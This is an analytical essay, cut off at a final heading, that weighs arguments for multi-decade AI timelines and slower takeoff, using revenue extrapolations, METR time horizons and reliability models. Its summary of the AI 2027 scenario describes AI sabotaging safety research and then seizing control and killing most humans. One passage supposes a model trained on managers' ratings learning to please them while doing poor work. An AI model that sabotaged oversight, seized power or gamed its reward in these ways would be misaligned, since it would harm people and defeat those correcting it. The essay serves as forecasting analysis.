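# Arguments for multi-decade AI timelines and a slower takeoff

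## What is being forecast, and what the two sides disagree about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff is the period between AI that matters economically and AI far beyond human ability, and it can be slow or fast whenever it begins. Opinions on both vary widely. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, while economists such as William Nordhaus thought more than a century might remain. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, cites both views in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) and places himself between them. He expects it to take about twenty years for AI to be able to do all the work a person can do from a computer. His essay is the fullest statement of the long-timeline case, though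 other authors have made parts of it independently.

### Which milestone

Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks when AI will be strong enough to take over the world if its goals were bad, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Erdil forecasts the full automation of remote work, when AI can do every job that a person can do from a computer. This excludes plumbing, nursing and other work that needs hands.

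Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median forecast date, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. For example, she counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed of progress. She also defines a far weaker milestone, adequacy, which is reached once AI systems could make any progress at all without people.

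Erdil estimates the date of his milestone from the total wages of remote workers and the computing power needed to replace them, so his forecast is about AI that does this work throughout the world economy. A laboratory could have a system able to do any single remote job years before there were enough chips to run it in every office. This probably explains some of the gap between his date and the earlier ones.

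### How fast, as distinct from when

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days). These categories don't specify when a takeoff begins. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that economists could check, which AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, lists alongside Bostrom's terms. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output doubles in four years at about 19% annual growth and in one year at 100%, while the world economy now grows at around 3% a year.

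A takeoff that counts as slow by this definition can still be very fast. Suppose AI labor substitutes perfectly for human labor, human output stays near 100 units, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 units to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was just over 1 unit, so the total had already risen from about 101 to 200, and a little human growth completes the earlier doubling. This takeoff counts as slow, although AI output rose from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. The test also depends on production statistics, and an AI system could become dangerous, or give one government a decisive advantage, before it adds much to measured output.

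Tom Davidson, who models takeoff speeds, instead measures takeoff by the share of human jobs AI can do, weighted by economic value. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Some people had called this scenario a slow takeoff, a label Davidson considers mistaken.

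A forecast with a late date can still predict very fast change. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his colleague at Epoch AI, put their timelines at 2045 or later in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*. They think an intelligence explosion is implausible, but they expect explosive economic growth after automation, with output doubling every year. An early date could also come with a slow takeoff. For example, an AI system might be able to do any remote job by 2029 but cost more per hour than the person it would replace, and new chip factories might take years to build. Economic growth might then climb from 3% to 6%, and later to 20%, as chips become cheaper and more plentiful.

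Matthew Barnett, another Epoch AI researcher, gave separate timelines for AI capabilities and their economic effect in a conversation with Erdil that Epoch AI published. He gave a median of 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, for AI capable enough to support 30% annual economic growth. He gave 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that the capabilities would produce it.

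Still, the answers are linked. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that an early date is evidence for a fast takeoff. He reasons that if modest increases in computing power and improvements in method are enough to automate coding, then getting from there to superintelligence probably doesn't take much more of either.

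### From Good's conjecture to *AI 2027*

The idea of runaway machine improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument supports continued improvement but doesn't establish how fast it would be. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can become very slow even though every step succeeds.

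In a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how fast an intelligence explosion would be and whether it would happen within one project or across many. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its own AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which participants nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected growth to spread over many firms that trade with and learn from one another, as it had in earlier economic transitions. Yudkowsky later recast the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence. The paper includes a section on whether an explosion would be local or distributed.

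*AI 2027* turned the local version into a detailed story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025. In Lifland's summary for AXRP, AI is helping AI software improve 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. By early 2027 it is close to fully automating coding, and China steals the model of the leading American company, which the story calls OpenBrain. AI systems improve themselves over the rest of 2027, and they go from automated coding to superintelligence, far better than the best people at every cognitive task, in about a year. A committee of officials and company staff sees signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research and votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, robots build more robots in 2028, and by 2030 AI systems control nearly everything and kill almost all humans. In the other they slow down for a few months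 and the American AI turns out to be safe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years for this, but it was not a median they shared. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031.

### The argument for short timelines

The story rests on an argument about inputs, chiefly computing power, or compute. Developers use training compute to produce a model, and experimental compute to test research ideas, often in smaller runs before committing to a large one. Inference compute runs the finished model, so it limits how many AI workers can operate at once and how fast they work. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods and data improve. Forecasters call training compute multiplied by this efficiency "effective compute". If a company trains with ten times as many operations as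 before, and its methods now need only a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

Lifland and his co-authors plot AI progress against effective compute rather than calendar time. Investment, chip supply and research staff cannot keep growing at recent rates, which would slow progress per year, but AI help with research could speed it up.

The disagreements begin with coding. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) puts the recent doubling time at four months and says that by July the best models often finished tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Lifland expects each doubling to need less effective compute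 than the one before. He reasons that AI should eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and that a curve doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity. He also finds it intuitive that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new abilities, while someone who can carry out a hundred-year project has little left to learn for a five-hundred-year one.

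The extrapolation ends at what the group calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The argument then moves to automating all AI research, including the parts that involve no code, and to a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up the research that produces still more capable AI. Lifland grants that new ideas become harder to find and that the balance between this and the feedback loop is very uncertain. But with the values his team estimated, going from automated coding to AGI in months or a year looked quite possible.

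Evidence from 2026 has mostly strengthened the claim about coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double the previous estimate. This evidence is limited because the largest gains are in software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. There is less evidence that progress in coding will extend to all of research. Wiblin observes that coding is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking share of staff time as AI takes it over. Automation of the long, messy tasks that remain could lag by many years.

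Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They have added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one based on revenue, and their timelines have become slightly shorter.

### Erdil's reply

Erdil disputes this argument on three points. First, he sees no trend that leads to full automation within a few years. Extrapolating the obvious economic measures, especially revenue, puts it roughly a decade away if growth doesn't slow, and he expects growth to slow. Second, he doubts that AI can speed up its own progress through software alone, because research needs compute for experiments and real-world data as well as thought, and because a researcher's job may be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Third, he thinks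 people overestimate how fast and cheap AI workers will be. Their intuitions come from narrow writing, coding and reasoning tasks, but AI becomes slower and more expensive as tasks get longer and require it to act on its own.

The dispute over software matters most for *AI 2027*, whose forecast depends on AI research accelerating before AI has changed much of the wider economy. In Erdil's view, AI first automates work broadly, the extra output pays for chips, factories and data, and AI progress speeds up substantially only after that. He considers such an economic explosion quite plausible, but because the acceleration would come after broad automation, it could not bring the date of broad automation much closer.

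His median forecast for full automation of remote work is about 20 years from April 2025, or around 2045, and he gives it about a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years. He gives about a 10% chance to a software-only singularity, in which better software drives runaway AI progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. His test for this is whether, at some time in the next decade, algorithmic progress in AI runs ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute at most doubles.

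That is a high bar. If algorithmic efficiency normally doubled every ten months, it would have to double every month for several months in a row, without a large delivery of chips. A threefold acceleration that lasted for years would not meet it, even though it would bring most forecasts forward considerably. The 10% is therefore compatible with AI speeding up AI research a lot.

The 10% estimate also seems low given Erdil's own opinion of his arguments. He calls his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong", and says that if they fail, the event is about as likely as not. An estimate of 10% then implies only about a one in five chance that they fail, which is a lot of confidence to place in such arguments. The ten-year window may explain part of this, since his arguments could fail and the singularity could still come after the window ends.

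### Erdil's position since the essay

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett left Epoch AI in 2025 for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Fortune reported that its website cites the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. At the end of May, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted in *How to fully automate software engineering* that AI would soon write the vast majority of lines of code, but that most engineering jobs would not immediately disappear as a result. They argued that full automation of the profession might come surprisingly late, probably after AI had taken over a large share of other white-collar work, but gave no date.

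Their standard is much stricter than the Automated Coder standard. It requires that technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise, whereas a company could prefer its AI to its engineers and still have good reason to employ both. The forecast about lines of code has held up in at least one place. Wiblin notes that Anthropic says its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code. Erdil and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to a shortage of realistic environments for training AI agents. Mechanize set out to relieve that shortage, so the diagnosis matches the firm's commercial interest.

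Erdil's April 2025 median appears to be the latest he has published, and in 2026 Ord still gave Erdil's date as 2045. But in an essay for Forethought, Ord reports that since 2023 Erdil's forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs has moved earlier, while Kokotajlo's has moved later.

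## Extrapolating AI revenue to the wages of remote work

Forecasting a date by extending a trend requires knowing what level of the trend corresponds to the goal. Erdil pointed out in April 2025 that no benchmark, or standardized test of AI models, measured the ability to automate remote work, so nobody could say which score would count as success. He thinks people who argue from the pace of recent progress are really extrapolating how impressive AI seems, and it is unclear how impressive a system has to be before it can do most remote jobs. Other trends give very different dates. Extrapolating labor's share of the US economy, for example, would put full automation a century or more away.

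Revenue is easier to interpret because it has a natural point of comparison, the total that employers now pay people for remote work. Erdil uses the revenue of NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips. NVIDIA publishes accounts every quarter, and its customers include AI laboratories, large technology companies and other buyers of data-center chips.

### The $20 trillion target

Workers receive about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) as pay. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 46% of US wages go to jobs that people can do from home. Multiplying the two shares gives about 28% of GDP, which Erdil puts at $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because remote jobs account for a smaller part of wages in most other countries.

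The last step is a judgment, and it implies that the wages of remote-capable jobs equal about 16% of output outside the United States, compared with 28% inside it. The target would also rise as the world economy grows, but 20 years of growth at 3% would not quite double it.

When Erdil wrote, NVIDIA's latest reported quarterly revenue was $39.3 billion, for the quarter ended January 26, 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). That is $157 billion at an annual rate, which would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion.

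### Three ways to extend the curve

Erdil finds that revenue would reach the target in seven or eight years if it kept growing at a constant rate of between 83% and 100% a year. He considers it unrealistic to assume no slowdown.

His second extrapolation is linear. NVIDIA had added roughly $20 billion of annualized revenue every quarter since early 2023, just after ChatGPT launched. At that pace, the seven doublings would take about 250 years, which he considers far too pessimistic.

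Erdil finds a curve between these two most plausible. If revenue grows linearly, its percentage growth rate halves each time revenue doubles, because the same yearly increase is added to a base twice as large. On Erdil's middle path, the growth rate falls by only about 30% per doubling.

Erdil cites the dot-com boom to show how suddenly growth can slow. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. Growth then slowed by a factor of ten. Their revenue is still below $10 trillion, and Erdil counts at most two further doublings after inflation. Revenue close to $10 trillion would mean somewhat more than two, but growth slowed sharply either way.

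This is a single case, and we can't use it to predict when a slowdown will start. A forecaster who applied the same lesson to internet companies in 1995 would have been right only after revenue had grown about another thirtyfold. Erdil also thinks AI can escape the limits that stopped the dot-com boom, but only once it has automated work across much of the economy.

### How the curves have done

Nvidia has reported seven more quarters of results since then. In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table extends each curve from the January 2025 quarter. Under constant growth, the lower figure is for a path that reaches $20 trillion in eight years, and the higher figure is for one that takes seven. The middle path is assumed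 to start at the same two growth rates.

| Quarter ended | Constant growth | Middle path | Straight line | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $53–56 billion | $52–54 billion | $49 billion | $46.7 billion |
| January 2026 | $72–79 billion | $67–71 billion | $59 billion | $68.1 billion |
| July 2026 | $98–111 billion | $83–90 billion | $69 billion | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $114–132 billion | $92–101 billion | $74 billion | $115.8 billion |

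Constant growth fits best, in its slower, eight-year version. The straight line is now too low by more than a third.

In mid-2025 the same test would have favored the straight line, and actual revenue was below even that. Erdil had good reason to expect a slowdown. NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter ended January 2024 was $22.1 billion, up 265% from a year earlier. Year-over-year growth fell to 78% a year later and to 62% in the results that NVIDIA (2025) published in November 2025. It then rose to 73% in the next quarter's results from NVIDIA (2026) and to 106% in the July quarter's results from NVIDIA (2026). On the middle path, growth should have fallen by more than 40% over the seven quarters, but it was higher at the end than at the start.

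This is evidence against the slowdown Erdil expected, but it covers only about one and a half of the seven doublings, and the dot-com boom lasted for ten doublings.

### How much depends on the slowdown

Erdil goes too far in saying that any allowance for a slowdown would give multi-decade timelines, and that the exact figure of 30% therefore affects the date but not the broader conclusion. Suppose revenue starts out doubling k times a year, and that rate falls by a fraction s with each doubling. Then n doublings take ((1 − s)^(−n) − 1) / (−k × ln(1 − s)) years. The next table gives the results for revenue that starts out doubling once a year, first from the January 2025 quarter and then from the October 2026 quarter.

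| Fall in growth rate per doubling | $20 trillion reached, from January 2025 | $20 trillion reached, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2032 |
| 10% | 2035 | 2034 |
| 20% | 2042 | 2037 |
| 30% | 2056 | 2043 |
| 50% (a straight line) | after 2200 | 2080s |

A slowdown of 10% per doubling would have added only about three years to the constant-growth forecast. For a forecast starting in January 2025, growth had to fall by about 23% per doubling to delay the date to Erdil's median of 2045. For one starting in the latest quarter, it has to fall by nearly a third. His preferred slowdown of 30% per doubling still gives a date in the 2040s, but 21 months without a slowdown have brought that date forward by about 13 years.

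The size of the target also matters more if growth slows. If the right target were $10 trillion, revenue would reach it one year sooner with constant growth from January 2025, but ten years sooner on the middle path, because the final doubling on that path is by far the slowest.

### What AI companies earn

Chip sales are one step removed from what customers pay for AI, so AI companies' revenue is a useful check. These companies usually publish a run rate, which Willison (2026) describes as typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. According to Anthropic's announcements, its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026 and $47 billion in May. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports, citing the filing for the company's stock-market listing, that the run rate reached $81 billion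 on October 31.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $40 billion in August, citing an internal message from co-founder Greg Brockman. The latest figure, about $50 billion for September, comes from a press report described in Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

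That report replaced a much higher number. In late September, unnamed sources had put OpenAI's run rate at almost $70 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). Business Today explains that investors had applied a reported 70% increase to the August figure of $40 billion. Press reports overstated Anthropic's run rate by a similar margin. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO* relayed a September report of more than $100 billion, but the company's filing gives about $71 billion for September 30, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The two companies also calculate run rates differently, so any total is approximate.

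With that caution, the latest figures add up to about $131 billion, compared with about $29 billion at the end of 2025. The total has doubled roughly every four and a half months. It needs a little over seven more doublings to reach $20 trillion, which would take about three years at this pace. So one obvious economic trend now points to a very short timeline, whereas Erdil could find none in April 2025. If the total's growth rate fell by 30% with each doubling, it would reach $20 trillion around 2040.

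There are already signs that growth is slowing. By Axios's figures, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but rose only 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion. The run rate grew at about the same pace in October, when it increased by $10 billion. Growth of 47% per quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, and the AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again because the company's newest model is strong. But the growth rate has dropped sharply as revenue has gotten larger, as Erdil predicted, and the drop has appeared in AI companies' revenue before it has appeared in chip sales.

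### Chip sales as a bet on future demand

When an employer pays for AI instead of a worker, the spending replaces a wage, but a cloud company that buys chips is betting that employers will do this once the chips are running. NVIDIA's revenue could therefore grow for years without much automation, and then collapse if the demand didn't arrive.

Some of the money behind this bet comes from suppliers. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26 billion of its shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NVIDIA spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It also announced partnerships with investment firms to raise over $500 billion of outside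 money for AI infrastructure, though these still depended on final agreements. It's unclear how much of this money will return to NVIDIA as chip orders, but sales a seller helps finance are weaker evidence of demand than other sales.

Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 11 times its revenue run rate. The Tech Portal reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

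On the other hand, demand for AI has been catching up with chip sales. NVIDIA's annualized revenue was more than nine times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, but only about three and a half times by October 2026. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and took in only $4.6 billion, according to Zvi, whereas in the first half of 2026 it spent nearly $9 billion and took in about $16 billion. If chip sales were only a bubble, customers' spending on AI would probably not be growing faster than chip sales.

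### If AI works for less than the wage

The $20 trillion target depends on customers paying as much for AI work as they now pay people. Competition could push the price far lower. If AI did every remote job for a tenth of the current wage, revenue at full automation would be $2 trillion. From its October 2026 level, NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in late 2028 with constant growth, and around the end of 2029 even if growth slowed by 30% per doubling. A large enough price cut therefore matters more than the dispute over the slowdown.

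There are two good replies. The first is that customers buy more work when it becomes cheaper. If the price fell to a tenth and people bought ten times as much, total spending would be unchanged. The second is that a low price requires plenty of chips. While computing power is scarce, employers bid against each other for it, so the price of an AI worker stays close to the value of its work. Erdil expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need a great deal of computing power, which would keep them expensive at first. His target is more reliable the longer chips stay scarce.

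NVIDIA would also receive only part of what customers pay, since AI companies, cloud providers and electricity suppliers each take a share, so $20 trillion of chip revenue is too high a threshold. However, some of today's revenue comes from tools that make workers more productive without replacing anyone, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

### If capability comes before revenue

When a laboratory first built a system that could do any remote job, its revenue would still come from older, weaker products. Revenue trends are therefore better for forecasting when such systems will be widely used than when they will be invented. That suits Erdil's milestone, but it makes his forecast less informative for someone worried about what a single powerful system could do.

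Anthropic's revenue run rate rose ninefold in ten months, mostly because of demand for Claude, especially its coding agent. NVIDIA's revenue rose by about 70% over roughly the same period. Chip revenue can't jump the way Anthropic's did, because factories limit how many chips NVIDIA can deliver. A sudden gain in AI capabilities would probably show up first in tests and in the AI labs' own work, then in AI companies' sales, and last in chip sales.

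## Why open-ended remote work may be hard to automate

AI revenue growth is more likely to slow if the remote work that AI can't yet do is much harder for it than the work it already does. Several people have argued that it is, for different reasons. Some of these reasons look weaker than they did in 2025.

### A month of work and a benchmark task

An analyst who works from home for a software company might start the month with a question from her manager about why customers are leaving and what to do about it. The manager doesn't say which customers matter most or how much the company can spend. She pulls figures from the billing system, reads support tickets, and asks a salesperson why two columns of an old spreadsheet don't match. In the second week the company changes its prices, which makes half of her analysis irrelevant. In the third week she persuades a reluctant engineer to redesign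 the cancellation page. At the end of the month nobody knows whether any of this worked, because most contracts don't come up for renewal until spring.

Benchmark tasks have few of the features of open-ended remote work. The model works alone with written instructions and the files it needs, and a program scores the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that METR's time-horizon tasks all had automatic scoring, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources. At METR, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read about 60 transcripts of failed runs and found that AI agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information.

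### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers well than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. The usual explanation is that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does them efficiently and we barely notice the effort. Formal reasoning is recent and our brains are bad at it, so machines can easily beat us at it.

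Erdil applies this to office work. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the online research that AI agents now do. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that requires acting independently, handling images and video, or keeping track of a lot of information. By this reasoning, the analyst's spreadsheet formulas are easy to automate, but working out what her manager wants is hard to automate because people have been reading each other's intentions for far longer than they have used spreadsheets.

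The paradox suggests an order in which AI will master tasks, but not when. It is also too easy to apply after the fact. Nobody has measured how well evolution prepared us for managing a project, so whenever AI fails at something, we can say that evolution must have made it easy for humans.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published seven weeks before his essay on long timelines, Erdil (2025) drew a more optimistic conclusion from similar reasoning. He argued that the brain shows what is sufficient for human-level ability: about 10^15 operations per second to run, about 10^24 operations of learning by age 30, the data a person sees in that time, and a learning algorithm compact enough to fit in the genome. He thought developers already had enough computing power and data for most tasks and lacked only the algorithm.

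He reasoned that evolution can't have used more than 10^45 operations to find that algorithm, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total and would use about 1,000 times more by 2030. If every tenfold increase up to 10^45 is equally likely to produce a good enough algorithm, the three expected by 2030 have about a 20% chance of doing so. He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then added that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood. Still, it shows that someone can accept Moravec's paradox and give human-level AI a real chance of arriving soon.

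Erdil also warned against basing forecasts on what AI can't do now. He reproduced a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, which didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. A list of obstacles from 2025 could become just as outdated.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, thought the biggest obstacle to automating this kind of work was that AI models don't improve with practice as employees do. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his show. He rated them 5 out of 10 and they didn't improve, whereas his human editors got better by noticing what he and his audience liked. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake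 and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong.

Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones improved, but the model lost this understanding when the session ended. The coding agent Claude Code works around this problem by summarizing its work so far and continuing from the summary, but Patel found that it sometimes undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

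Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that this might take another 5 to 10 years and would come gradually. As evidence, he pointed to the effort developers put into training models on particular programs. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn for themselves, since people don't rehearse every program they might ever use.

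I think this inference is weak, because a company would pay to train a model on Excel even if doing so earned money for only a year. Such training might also teach models how to learn. Erdil and colleagues expect that models trained in enough varied environments will be able to improve from their own successes and failures at work.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that the obstacle matters much. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei expects models to learn from the text in their context window (the text they can take into account at once) in a way that falls between human short-term and long-term learning. Zvi adds that what a model learns on the job might not last anyway if a new model replaced it every two months. In *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, Zvi argues that companies will reorganize around what models can do instead of waiting for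 one that fits an existing job.

A company could make the analyst's job much easier to automate by splitting it into small pieces and keeping written records of everything each piece needs. But someone has to decide how to split the job, and Erdil's milestone requires AI to do that too.

This obstacle delays automation but could make takeoff faster once it is overcome. Unlike people, copies of an AI model could directly combine what they learned in thousands of different jobs. In June 2025 Patel thought such a system might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. By December he expected early versions to be too limited to give the first company that built one a decisive lead.

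### Work whose results are hard to check

Developers train AI agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell success from failure. Erdil and colleagues note that it is easy to check whether new code passes a good set of existing tests. It is much harder to grade how well a model handled a customer who didn't quite know what they wanted, whether its code will be easy to maintain, or whether it avoided early decisions that are hard to reverse.

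Long tasks also delay feedback. Patel points out that a model may need to work on a computer for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the task correctly. In the analyst's case, the result takes months. A developer can run thousands of copies at once to get more attempts, but each result still takes just as long. The developer could use a quicker measure, such as a rating of the report by the analyst's manager, but the model might then learn to write reports that managers like even if the results are poor.

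The strongest counterargument is that developers could build better training environments. Erdil and colleagues propose first training models on records of professionals at work, so that the models succeed at least some of the time, and then using reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces that include more of the real job. When they wrote in May 2025, most training environments didn't let a model work with more than two others, and a standard tool for connecting models to the messaging program Slack couldn't search messages. They expect richer environments to give AI agents broader skills, as larger collections of text did for language models.

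These environments still seem some way from simulating whole jobs. In its 2026 advertisement *Software Engineer*, Erdil's start-up Mechanize describes each training task as a self-contained challenge with an automated grader, and says that models still fail at the parts of software engineering that require judgment.

Amodei thinks models can learn hard-to-check work by practicing on work that is easy to check. Zvi mostly agrees, though he expects skills to transfer less well the further a task is from the training. In 2026 the largest gains in coding came on tasks with easily checked results, which suggests the transfer is only partial. If transfer stays partial, AI could do nearly all of a company's programming while people still decide what to build and whether it was worth building.

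### Reliability over long tasks

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Around 2014, he took a test ride in a Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was almost ready. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, recorded in October 2025, he said that self-driving was still far from finished. He calls the work of making it reliable a "march of nines", because going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. His team added two or three nines in five years.

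Karpathy expects something similar for AI agents, which he thinks should be judged as employees. In 2025 he found that they lacked intelligence, memory and the ability to use a computer properly, and he guessed that fixing this would take about a decade. He admitted the estimate was mostly intuition from some 15 years in the field. Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this they provide, though he agreed that software spreads far more easily than cars.

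In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, measured by how long a person would take, so it is less likely to complete longer tasks. If H is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H). An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Suppose H is 12 hours. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. It has a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a 160-hour month of work.

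Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant and fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. In this model, the chance of success is 0.5^((t/H)^k), where t is the length of the task and H is the length at which the chance of success is 50%. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much this changes the results for the same 12-hour horizon.

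| | Constant failure rate | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.9 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 10% | 13% | 24% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.01% | 0.08% | 4% |

If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, long tasks are more feasible and short ones less dependable than a constant rate would imply. Hamilton's estimates persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate. However, METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) 20 times longer than Hamilton's. We therefore know very little about how long a task can be before an agent stops being highly reliable.

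Hamilton also found no link between a model's size and k. More powerful models failed less often overall, but unlike people, they didn't seem to get better at the later parts of a task. If that is right, larger models make fewer mistakes without getting better at recovering from them. He cautions that the data are limited.

There may be a simpler explanation, which Ord raised in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and never fails on the other half. Its average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 63% on two-hour tasks and 53% on four-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

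Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that curves like METR's can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's repeated runs that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. In older data, it seemed to become more likely for all five of the strongest models. In newer data, this pattern depended on which tasks Zhao included, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, so the human advantage in recovering from mistakes remains unproven.

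### How much time reliability adds

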